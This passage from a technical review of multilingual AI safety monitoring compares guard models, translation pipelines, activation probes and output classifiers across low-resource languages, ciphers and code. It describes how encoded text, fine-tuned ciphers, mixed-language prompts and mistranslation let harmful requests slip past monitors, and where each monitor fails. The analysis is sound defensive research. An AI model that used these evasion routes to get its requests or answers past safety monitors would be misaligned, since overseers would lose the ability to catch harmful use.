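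Models can also refuse to translate harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations from a standard test collection, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, for 0.12%. The sentences mentioned subjects such as drugs and explosives. One sentence, about an apartment exploding as an official arrived, was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gives one example of Claude 3.5 declining to translate offensive content and another of it declining for copyright reasons.

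Conventional translation services usually translate harmful text that a language model may refuse to translate. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used this difference to prepare training data. A guard model picked out the unsafe examples, which went to Google's translation service, and a language model translated the rest. An operator can't sort incoming requests this way, because finding the unsafe ones is the purpose of the pipeline. But the operator can send requests the language model refuses to translate to a conventional translator, or treat a refusal as a reason for closer review.

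### Slurs, idioms and mixed languages

A fluent mistranslation is harder to catch than a refusal, because nothing signals that it is wrong. In 2018, Reuters reported on a Burmese Facebook post that called for killing all "kalars" (a slur for the Rohingya minority) in Myanmar. Facebook's translation read "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The tool was for readers rather than moderators, but no English filter could have found the threat in that sentence. Facebook switched the feature off on August 28 of that year, according to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts*.

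Facebook was translating Burmese again by January 2020, when it made the opposite mistake. Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020) reports that it turned the name into an obscenity and took more than 24 hours to correct the error. Google Translate got the name right, so the fault lay with Facebook's translator rather than the language. A filter that read Facebook's translations would have flagged harmless news about a state visit.

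*Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* (Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse, 2023) gives several examples of Google Translate mistranslating Hausa insults. It turned *dan iska* ("rascal"), the most common offensive term in their data, into "and iska". *Wawa jaki*, which calls someone an idiot and a donkey, became "wow what", and *dan jaka*, an insult about a person's parentage, became "and jackets". Short phrases without context are harder to translate than full sentences, and the service may have improved since. But insults are often short phrases, and people do post them on their own.

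Translation can also add abuse that was not in the original. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* that this happened in up to 5% of cases, depending on the language, and tended to be worst when translating into low-resource languages. A filter translates out of those languages, so its rate may differ. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) lists other serious errors, including wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings. Reversed meanings are especially dangerous for a filter because they could turn a question about avoiding a fake account into a question about opening one.

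Many people also mix languages or write one language in another's script. Adam and colleagues found many posts that combined Hausa and English, and Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters. Such text can cause errors in the pipeline before translation begins. Translated training data may also lack such text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for 46 languages, instructed its translation system to write Hindi in its own script and never in Latin letters.

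*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models that read the text directly, using hateful statements without slurs or swear words and harmless statements that resembled hate. In romanised Hindi, all three had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92. The script may not be the only cause, because the models did almost as badly in Arabic in its normal script, at 0.55 to 0.59. A translator that can read romanised Hindi might help, but the study didn't test one.

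### X-Guard: a pipeline for 132 languages

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a complete translate-then-filter system. It identifies the language, translates anything that isn't English, and passes the result to a 3-billion-parameter model, which writes a short assessment before labelling the text safe or unsafe. The translator, mBART-50, originally covered about 50 languages. The researchers suspected that it had seen little harmful text, so they trained it further on AI-written answers to harmful requests, put into 132 languages by Google's translation service.

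This training improved the translator considerably, as measured by BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages the translator already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the new ones.

To test the whole system, Upadhayay and Behzadan had 500 English texts translated into the other languages. The classifier labeled 97.2% of the English originals correctly, and 70.4% of the texts after translation into another language and back.

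| | English originals | After translation and back |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |

Translation hid much of the harm, and it also made many harmless texts look harmful. A simple model shows how severe the loss was. Suppose a share s of the texts came back as good as the originals, and the rest came back so garbled that the classifier flagged a fixed share g of them whether or not they were harmful. Then

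0.96s + g(1 − s) = 0.65 for harmful texts, and 0.01s + g(1 − s) = 0.23 for harmless ones.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.95s = 0.42, so s is about 44% and g about 40%. The system performed as if more than half of the texts had lost all useful information about harm, though the actual damage must have varied in degree. The test was harsher than real use in one way, because each text went through two translations, while a message from a Swahili speaker needs only one.

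The comparison with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta that reads each language directly, is mixed. The figures are accuracies.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard was better in four languages and worse in three, and the averages were close, at 77.8% and 79.3%. It did worst in French and Spanish, which are among the easiest languages to translate into English. This suggests a fault in the translator rather than a limit of the method. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures, and they suspect that using one small model for 132 languages made it worse at each one. They call the system a proof of concept.

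X-Guard did better on prompts that place a question in one language among questions in others. It translates each part separately, and it classified 83 of 100 such prompts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Half of the prompts were harmless, so flagging everything would have scored 50. X-Guard's language detector looks specifically for this format, so the result may not apply to prompts that switch between Hausa and English within a sentence.

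### Could translation match OMNIGUARD?

Verma and colleagues did not test a translate-then-filter pipeline, and no published study appears to compare one with an internal monitor on the same requests. Their tables do allow an estimate of the pipeline's accuracy. A perfect translator would restore the English originals of their translated benchmarks, so Llama Guard 3 would be as accurate on the translator's output as it is on those originals.

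| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, all 73 languages | Llama Guard 3, English only | OMNIGUARD, all 73 languages | OMNIGUARD, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 70.0 | 97.3 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| Forbidden Questions | 53.3 | 78.8 | 89.6 | 93.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 67.8 | 99.0 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| SaladBench | 46.3 | 67.0 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Jigsaw toxicity | 62.3 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 93.2 |
| AdvBench | 70.3 | 98.1 | 86.6 | 90.0 |
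| Average | 61.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 92.0 |

Perfect translation would raise Llama Guard 3 from 61.7% to 85.4%, closing about 24 of the 25 points between it and OMNIGUARD. The gap would still vary widely by benchmark. Llama Guard 3 would clearly beat OMNIGUARD on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AdvBench, but it would score 20 points lower on SaladBench, where it misses a third of the harmful requests even in English. Perfect translation would also raise OMNIGUARD's score, to 92.0%.

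The estimate assumes that the pipeline always identifies the language, loses nothing in translation, and can decode the 20 cipher languages, which make up more than a quarter of the 73. Five of the six benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the estimate gives almost no information about false alarms.

Without the ciphers, perfect translation would add about 8 points to Llama Guard 3's accuracy instead of 24. On natural languages, Llama Guard 3 averages about 77.4% and OMNIGUARD 86.2%. These averages include a seventh benchmark, and the Llama Guard figure uses the same assumed split of languages as before.

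If the filter missed every mistranslated request, the pipeline's accuracy would be roughly 85.4% × (1 − f), where f is the share of requests that translation ruins. The pipeline would beat Llama Guard without translation only if f were below about 9%. Native speakers who rated a sample of translations for Zhang and colleagues found about 4% poor or unintelligible. At that rate, the pipeline's accuracy would be about 82%, better than Llama Guard alone but worse than OMNIGUARD. Those translations were from English, so the rate for Yoruba into English could be quite different. With a translator as weak as X-Guard's, it would be better not to translate.

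Real requests may also be harder to translate than these benchmarks, which began as English sentences. Sabadin and colleagues object to machine-translated tests because people don't speak the way translations read. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites sharp drops in F1 for English-centred guard models on prompts fully adapted to African languages. But culturally adapted requests don't always draw more unsafe answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, the model that OMNIGUARD monitors, gave unsafe answers to 5.6% of translated prompts and 4.5% of culturally adapted ones. A fair comparison of the two approaches would need harmful requests written by native speakers, along with harmless ones on the same subjects.

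## How well do guard models and output classifiers cover other languages?

Many guard models learn to recognize harm in other languages from translated English examples. Their coverage depends on which languages the developers include, how good the translations are, and how well the training carries over to the languages left out. The same factors affect output classifiers, which check the assistant's answers.

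### How developers make multilingual training data

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how NVIDIA turned an English safety dataset into training data for nine languages, in four steps:

1. A language model separates general examples, such as a question about robbing a house, from examples tied to a particular culture.
2. Another model rewrites the cultural examples for the target country, changing names, places, festivals and ethnic groups. The developers drop any rewrite that a panel of models labels differently from the original.
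3. Google Translate translates everything.
4. The developers translate each text back into English and keep it only if an English guard model gives the same verdict as before.

An older NVIDIA guard, built on the same Llama model but trained only in English, averaged an F1 of 64.2 out of 100 across eight multilingual tests. Training on plain translations raised the average to 81.7. Adding cultural rewriting, examples of disguised requests and stricter filtering raised it to 84.2, so translation accounts for most of the gain. The filtering lets developers check examples in languages they can't read, but it probably also discards subtle ones, because the English guard's label is most likely to change on those.

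*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate to extend NVIDIA's data to ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each. One of its examples of culture-specific harm is a Marathi request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, which annotators labelled unsafe but other developers might well allow. Some differences between guard models therefore come from different policies rather than failures to understand a language.

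*HaloGuard 1.0* focuses on telling harmful requests apart from similar harmless ones. Its developers wrote 46 safety policies, divided them into 2,940 subcategories, and paired harmful requests with harmless ones that share their topic and much of their vocabulary. For example, a request for help opening a fake bank account might be paired with a question about how banks detect such accounts. They translated both requests in each pair into 46 languages. In an early version, they had translated only the harmful requests, and the guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

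The developers found translation hardest to check in African languages. When one model refused a translation in Swahili, an English keyword filter missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless example. Another model often produced repetitive loops in Yoruba. A third model, meant to check that translations kept their harmful intent, rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers then turned off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

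### Does a guard have to train on every language?

*CREST* chose its 13 training languages by measuring which languages have similar representations in XLM-R, an older multilingual model. The developers translated the same harmful requests into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's activations for each language, and grouped the languages into eight clusters. They trained on one or two languages per cluster and tested on 11 low-resource languages they had left out of training.

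The table compares the guards' F1 scores in languages they were trained on with their scores in other languages. The CultureGuard scores come from Bramhecha and colleagues, who ran it on their own test set. The tests differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Guard model | Trained on | Score | Not trained on | Average score | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, large version | English (one of 13) | 86.3 | 11 low-resource languages | 84.8 | Icelandic, 82.6 |
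| CREST, small version | English (one of 13) | 83.7 | 11 low-resource languages | 81.5 | Thai, 77.7 |
| CultureGuard | Hindi (one of 9) | 83.1 | Nine other Indian languages | 81.3 | Malayalam, 78.9 |
| IndicGuard | English and ten Indian languages | 88.0 | Six other South Asian languages | 79.8 | Konkani, 75.3 |

The average drop is about two points for the first three guards and eight for IndicGuard. In Konkani, IndicGuard loses almost 13 points, although poor translations of the test requests may account for some of that.

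Training a classifier on the target language adds little. In a separate CREST experiment, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, while classifiers trained only on the language being tested scored 84.7 and 85.6. IndicGuard beat CultureGuard by 6.6 points in the nine Indian languages that only IndicGuard was trained on, and by 5.6 points in Hindi, which both were trained on. Most of IndicGuard's lead must therefore come from something other than language coverage, perhaps the similarity between its training data and its test set.

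The variety of training languages seems to matter more, at least at first. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of training languages from two to four, the average F1 on requests in 17 languages rose from 79.1 to 84.3. With twelve training languages it reached only 85.3. But transfer to a new language works only if the underlying model was already pretrained on it. CREST's underlying model, XLM-R, was pretrained on all 100 languages CREST covers before its safety training.

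These tests mostly use translated requests, which may make transfer look easier than it is. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific examples collected from native sources, the large version of CREST scored 56.8, below the small version's 69.4.

### Does it help to reason before giving a verdict?

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained a guard to explain its reasoning before it labels a request. They started with 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, with explanations written by GPT-4o mini. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, gradually introducing harder requests that contained slang and local references. They measured difficulty by translating each request back into English and checking how far its meaning had moved from the original.

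The guard transferred well to new languages. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text, its F1 was 91.0 in the training languages and 86.9 in new ones. On MultiJail, the scores were 97.4 and 96.2. Placing a harmful request among harmless questions in lower-resource languages lowered its average F1 on MultiJail only from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7.

However, four of the five main benchmarks contain little besides harmful text, so these scores barely penalize false alarms. Yang and colleagues also didn't test MrGuard without the explanations, so it's unclear how much reasoning contributed. Joshi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 with reasoning on and off. On requests from PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, reasoning lowered its average F1 from 72.3 to 68.5 across the nine languages they used. In Thai, its weakest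 language, reasoning raised the score from 44.3 to 51.5. Reasoning may therefore help most in languages where a guard otherwise performs poorly, but it isn't a general solution.

### Where good averages hide failures

HaloGuard's smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on English benchmarks, compared with 86.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a recent multilingual guard from Alibaba, and 75.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. On PolyGuardPrompts, however, the same version produced the following results.

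| Languages | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 87.1 |
| European | 1.0% | 16.2% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 86.4 |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% | 85.9 |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% | 66.2 |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% | 66.6 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but they appear to cover only Hindi and Thai. The paper's overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which has no other languages from those groups. Judging by the published error rates, about 43% of the requests are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 60. HaloGuard scores only slightly higher in Hindi and Thai, although it was trained on both.

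PolyGuard scores about 83 in both languages on the same test, so the problem lies with HaloGuard rather than with the languages. HaloGuard's developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of their data for Indian languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. But HaloGuard works well in European languages, where the share is even lower, at 26.7%. A shortage of harmful examples should also make a guard flag too little rather than too much. The developers also trained HaloGuard on seven African languages, including Swahili, but published no results for them.

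CREST has a milder version of the same problem. In Thai, its large model averages 90.3 on three benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, slightly above its English average of 88.7. On the three benchmarks that also include harmless requests, it averages 79.1 in Thai and 84.0 in English. This suggests that it flags more requests in Thai, both harmful and harmless.

Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones. But their published percentages are consistent only if about 0.2% of the test requests, or one in 450, counted as harmless. The standard version of XSTest has 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, so the labels were probably wrong. If the researchers used that version, IndicGuard flagged 263 requests in total, at least 63 of them harmless.

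A very high score can also come from an easy test. In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) translated English requests into nine Asian languages, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of ordinary harmful requests in English and 49.6% in the other languages, while OpenAI's moderation tool caught 59.7% and 29.4%. Shan and Yang also built a guard from SeaLLM, a model specialized in Southeast Asian languages. With instructions alone, SeaLLM caught 15.1% of harmful and disguised requests. After training on 14,800 examples, it caught 97.2%, and 98.9% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

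SeaLLM evidently needed safety training as well as knowledge of the languages. But the near-perfect result probably overstates how well the guard would work in practice. The training examples came from only 1,480 English requests, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well. Most of the harmful requests came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a collection of everyday instructions, so the guard could tell them apart by topic and style. Shan and Yang also didn't test any language missing from the training data.

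### What changes when a classifier reads the answer?

An output classifier judges the assistant's answer, so disguising a harmful request as fiction or research is less effective. The classifier can check the finished answer, or check it as it is being written and stop the assistant when the score passes a threshold. One version of Qwen3Guard checks the answer token by token.

Checking every token creates more opportunities for false alarms in languages that need more tokens. Suppose each check has a 0.01% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer, and the checks are independent. An answer of 500 tokens then has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. If the same answer takes 940 tokens in another language, a ratio close to the median Somide found for African languages, the chance rises to 9.0%. Real checks aren't independent because they cover much of the same text, so the difference would be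 smaller. A developer could also reduce it by checking each sentence instead of each token.

IndicGuard labels requests and answers separately, so we can see when having the answer helps. When it labels an answer, its input also includes the request. The table shows its average F1 in the six languages it wasn't trained on.

| Type of example | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 77.8 | 79.9 |
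| Disguised requests | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| Culture-specific harm | 77.8 | 74.2 |
| All | 79.8 | 81.9 |

Checking the model's answer helps most when the request is disguised. But on culture-specific harm, IndicGuard scored lower on answers than on requests in all six languages. This may be because an answer can offend through an implication that only local people notice, whereas the request often names the sensitive subject.

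### Are answers easier to judge in other languages?

Joshi and colleagues tested several guard models on the requests and answers in PolyGuardPrompts. The table shows F1 in English and average F1 across eight other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. F1 depends on how common harmful examples are, which may differ between requests and answers, so the gap between languages is more informative than the scores.

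| Guard model | Requests: English | Requests: other languages | Answers: English | Answers: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's English-trained guard | 82.7 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.2 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.8 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 51.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 84.2 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| PolyGuard | 87.5 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 73.8 |
| CultureGuard | 83.9 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 72.7 |

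The language gap for NVIDIA's English-trained guard shrinks from 28 points on requests to 8 on answers. Its score in Japanese rises from 41.8 on requests to 62.2 on answers. Answers are usually longer, so they may contain more words that the guard recognizes. The gap also narrows for Llama Guard 3 and CultureGuard but widens slightly for the other three guards. Checking answers might therefore help a lot when the guard was trained mainly on English, but it probably won't eliminate the language gap for a multilingual guard.

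The table also shows that a newer guard isn't necessarily a better one. Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 in every column.

Most of these answers are translations of English text. In practice, an assistant may write awkward Swahili or switch to English halfway through, and these scores don't measure how well the guards handle such answers. Answers that open with a warning and then give harmful details can also mislead a classifier, as they misled the automatic judge in the government institutes' joint test.

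Some harmful answers look harmless on their own. If someone asks for a letter falsely confirming their address to open a fake bank account, the result may look just like a genuine letter. A classifier has to read the request as well to notice the fraud, so it again depends on understanding the user's language. By the time it blocks the letter, the assistant has used the computation to write it. If the assistant can take actions, such as submitting the application, the classifier has to check each one before it happens.

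### What can each monitor see that the others miss?

Guard models and output classifiers work only from the text, so they can miss harm that is detectable in the activations of the assistant's model. This is most likely when the assistant handles the language better than the classifier does. The internal monitor of Aziz and colleagues, for example, flagged most of the harmful Amharic requests that Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse. An internal monitor might also catch the false letter as the assistant writes it, because the model's activations still depend on the request even though the letter looks genuine.

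An internal monitor is limited by how well the assistant handles the language. If the assistant handles Lao poorly, its activations may not differ between fraudulent and honest requests. An operator can instead build a guard on a model that works well in Lao, as Shan and Yang did, and can replace the guard later without changing the assistant.

An output classifier can also catch harmful answers that the assistant's model does not identify as harmful. For example, if a parent asks in Hausa how much medicine to give a child, the assistant might confidently state a dangerous dose. The request is not suspicious, and the model's activations may not be either, but a classifier that can process Hausa and identify the dose as wrong could still stop the answer.

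## Can the monitors read encoded text?

Encoded text is text rewritten by a fixed rule. If the rule moves every letter one place along the alphabet, for example, "bank" becomes "cbol". Encoded text poses a different problem from a rare language. A translator can lose the word "fake" from a Swahili request, but undoing a letter shift recovers every word, because the encoded text still contains all the information in the original. The hard part is finding the rule. A program can try all 25 ways to shift the alphabet, but it can't try all of the about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange it.

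The assistant's model may handle encoded English worse than Swahili. A model can learn from ordinary writing in even a low-resource language, but hardly anyone writes in shifted letters. The tokenizer probably splits "cbol" ("bank" with each letter shifted forward by one) into fragments unrelated to banking, and the model's layers may never turn them into activations like those for "bank".

### OMNIGUARD's results on 20 ciphers

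Verma and colleagues tested OMNIGUARD on 20 cipher languages. Fourteen were letter shifts, and the rest included Base64 and other standard computer encodings. The ciphers had far lower U-Scores than natural languages, and OMNIGUARD's accuracy averaged 73.06% on ciphers, compared with 86.22% on natural languages.

Five of the seven benchmarks in these averages contain only harmful requests, so it helps to compare the results with those of a monitor that flags everything or nothing.

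| Monitor | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| PolyGuard | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| AegisGuard Permissive | 59.1% | 44.2% |
| OMNIGUARD | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Flagging everything | 85.9% | 85.9% |

PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 let most encoded requests through. AegisGuard Defensive scores higher on ciphers than in low-resource languages, which suggests that it flags text it can't interpret. OMNIGUARD's score of 73% is ambiguous too, because a monitor that flagged 82% of encoded texts at random would get the same score.

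Verma and colleagues trained OMNIGUARD on eight of the ciphers and kept twelve for testing, but they report only one average for all 20. We can roughly estimate the average for the twelve unseen ciphers from OMNIGUARD's 81.88% average on the 36 languages it had not trained on, 24 natural and 12 cipher. If the natural languages averaged 86.2%, the unseen ciphers averaged about 73.2%, almost the same as all 20 together. If the natural languages averaged one point less, the cipher figure would be two points higher. Training on a particular cipher therefore seems to have made little difference. But eight of the twelve unseen ciphers are letter shifts, and OMNIGUARD had trained on six other shifts, so only the remaining four ciphers test whether it can handle a new kind of rule.

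### Does any meaning get through?

OMNIGUARD sometimes detected harm fairly well in languages where Llama judged sentiment at close to chance. With ciphers, Llama may still understand part of the text. A few recognizable fragments could show that a request is about weapons but not whether a sentence is positive or negative. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned surface features, such as a text's length or how unusual its characters are.

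The comparison is also uneven, because the sentiment judgements were Llama's own answers, while the harm judgements came from a classifier trained on its activations. A fairer comparison would use a sentiment classifier trained on the same activations.

Researchers could test whether OMNIGUARD responds to meaning by encoding harmless requests with the same rules. If it flagged encoded requests for recipes as often as encoded requests for help with fraud, it would be reacting to the encoding. If it passed the recipe requests but flagged encoded questions about how banks spot fake accounts, it would be detecting the topic but not the intent.

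*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect conversations about biological weapons, then encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that the model could not read. The probes' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67. After the researchers trained the model to read each cipher, the same probes scored 0.96 to 0.99, close to the main probe's 0.999 on plain text.

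Surface features can't easily explain this improvement, because the probes stayed the same and only the model changed. The main obstacle for the probes was evidently that the model couldn't read the ciphers. This is encouraging for internal monitors, because a model that can't read a request is also unlikely to answer it usefully.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) also tested probes on models that had learned ciphers. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer could use this to teach the model a cipher that the company's filters can't read. The models tested were versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and some of the ciphers hid a message inside innocent-looking text.

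| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, by cipher |
|---|---|
| Probe, ciphers in its training data | 100% |
| Probe, new ciphers | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| The customized model, asked to check its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| A 2024 Claude model, told to look for hidden messages | 45.8% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% to 0.2% |

Every encoded request in the test was harmful, so the probe could have achieved its excellent results by detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

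This may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of He and colleagues. Their probes worked on ciphers after training only on plain text, whereas the probe for Llama 3.1 70B did poorly until its training data included at least one family of ciphers. Adding encoded examples that were all harmful could simply have taught the probe to flag encoded text. Calibration is another possible explanation, because He and colleagues reported AUROC, while the other study reported accuracy, which falls if encoding pushes scores below a threshold set on plain text.

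### Requests written as program code

Verma and colleagues also tested requests rewritten as short Python programs, in three formats. For this experiment they trained OMNIGUARD only on English. Its accuracy started at about 50%, no better than guessing, but rose to nearly 100% in all three formats after fewer than five examples. Guard models improved much more slowly.

The comparison favours OMNIGUARD in two ways. OMNIGUARD used the examples to update its classifier, while the guard models only received them in their input. Verma and colleagues also left out guards that already scored at least 90% without examples, because their training data had probably included similar code. An operator choosing a guard would want to know about the excluded ones.

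The test may also have been easy, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of instructions, and the harmless texts came from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. A classifier could learn to distinguish instructions from comments without learning anything about harm. The result does show that an operator can adapt a small classifier quickly when a new format appears. The operator would need to test it on harmless programming requests in the same format to find out how well it works on real traffic.

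### Decoding before filtering

A filter that can't read encoded text can still work if another program decodes the text first. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added such a step to Llama Guard 3. The program tries to decode the request as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the request is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries each letter shift and keeps the first result that a language detector identifies as English. The researchers also trained the model on 940 disguised harmful requests.

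Together, these changes raised the detection rate from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64 and from 4.8% to 84.9% for shifted letters. The next table shows the separate effects of decoding and training, averaged over ten kinds of disguise. The false positive rates are calculated from a score that combines them with the detection rates.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Detection rate | False positive rate on ordinary requests |
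|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With training | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

The program could undo only three of the ten disguises: Base64, shifted letters and Zulu. If decoding made no difference to the other seven, it must have raised the average detection rate for these three from about 13% to 75%. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.6% of the same requests in plain English, so decoding restored most of the detection lost to encoding.

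Training raised the detection rate more than decoding did, but all 940 training examples were harmful. The guard may have learned to treat any disguised text as harmful, and the test can't rule this out because none of its harmless requests were encoded. Decoding avoids this problem because it turns an encoded recipe back into an ordinary one before the guard sees it. It also added only 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333, and nearly all of the added time was spent trying letter shifts.

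Decoding works only for encodings on the operator's list, and even those can be hard to recognize. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that also decodes Base64 first, because encoded requests otherwise resemble harmless ones. It searches for runs of characters that Base64 uses, but these include every English letter, so a reliable detector must also check that the decoded result makes sense.

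Such mistakes could be a particular problem for other languages. Because a Swahili request is neither Base64 nor Zulu, the system built by Yang and colleagues would try letter shifts on it. If the language detector mistook one of the resulting strings for English, the guard would receive nonsense instead of a Swahili request it might have understood. Identifying all supported natural languages before trying any shifts would reduce this risk.

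### Training on encoded text or flagging it

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a way to train a guard on encoded text without teaching it that encoding means harm. Its developers applied the same encodings and formats to both harmful and harmless requests, producing about 210,000 altered examples. They wanted the guard to become familiar with common disguises and did not expect it to learn to decode arbitrary text. The model that checked data quality couldn't decode the altered examples, so the developers skipped the check for them. They also didn't translate these examples, so the guard's training data in other languages included none.

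An operator could also flag encoded text without reading it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by dividing a text's length in characters by its number of tokens. Encoded text splits into shorter tokens than ordinary English. In the paper's example, 613 characters of an English speech took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a letter shift, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold of 2.92 characters per token for GPT-4o's tokenizer, this method distinguished encoded prompts from plain English with over 99% accuracy.

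The method works much less well for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text can also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using a second tokenizer, trained mainly on English, to recognize these scripts. That wouldn't help with languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Swahili. Somide reports a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word for African languages as for English. At that ratio, a language with words as long as English ones would have about 2.5 characters per token, which is low enough for the method to treat ordinary text as encoded. Longer words would raise the figure, but an operator should test the method on ordinary Swahili before using it to block anything.

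Even a perfect detector of encoded text would not show whether the text is harmful. Programmers often have legitimate reasons to paste encoded data into a request, so blocking every request that contains it would block many harmless ones. The method is more useful for deciding which requests to decode or examine more closely.

### Checking the answer

An output classifier doesn't need to read an encoded request if the assistant answers it in plain language. But a model that has learned a cipher can also answer in it. The operator could decode the answer if they know the cipher, or withhold answers that no monitor can interpret. Withholding them would also block some legitimate answers, such as a file converted to Base64 for a programmer.

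An internal monitor may check an encoded request before the assistant has understood it. The assistant may decode the request later, in its written reasoning or by running a program. OMNIGUARD classifies only the request, so it could miss harm that becomes clear only after decoding. The probes that He and colleagues built update their score with each new token, so they could catch it. An operator whose monitor checks only requests could get some of the same benefit by running it again on any text the assistant decodes.

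## What happens when the request is an image or speech?

Someone who wants help opening a fake bank account can photograph a handwritten note or leave a voice message instead of typing. Images present a monitor with three problems: an image may contain writing, like the note; it may be harmful in itself, like a graphic scene of violence; or it may be harmful only when combined with the question. A photo of an identity card is ordinary, and so is the question "Can you help me open an account with this?", but if the card belongs to a stranger, the combination is a request for help with fraud. Speech also contains words, along with a voice and background sounds.

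The options resemble those for text. An internal monitor can use the activations the assistant's model computes from the image or recording, and a guard model can process the image or recording directly. Instead of translating the request, a pipeline can convert it to text by extracting written words, captioning pictures or transcribing speech, and then filter that text.

### Matching pictures with captions

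Verma and colleagues chose OMNIGUARD's layers for images and speech with the same U-Score they used for languages. They compared an image with its caption, or a recording with its transcript, instead of a sentence with its translation, and again subtracted the similarity of mismatched pairs. For images, they used Molmo 7B, an open model that accepts pictures and text, and 517 examples from a general test of such models. The score peaked at layer 22 of 28. For speech, they used LLaMA-Omni 8B and 636 recordings, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32.

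Molmo generated the captions itself, which weakens the image result because the score partly measures how consistent the model is with its own captions. If Molmo failed to detect the name on an identity card, the name would be missing from both the activation and the caption, and the score wouldn't drop.

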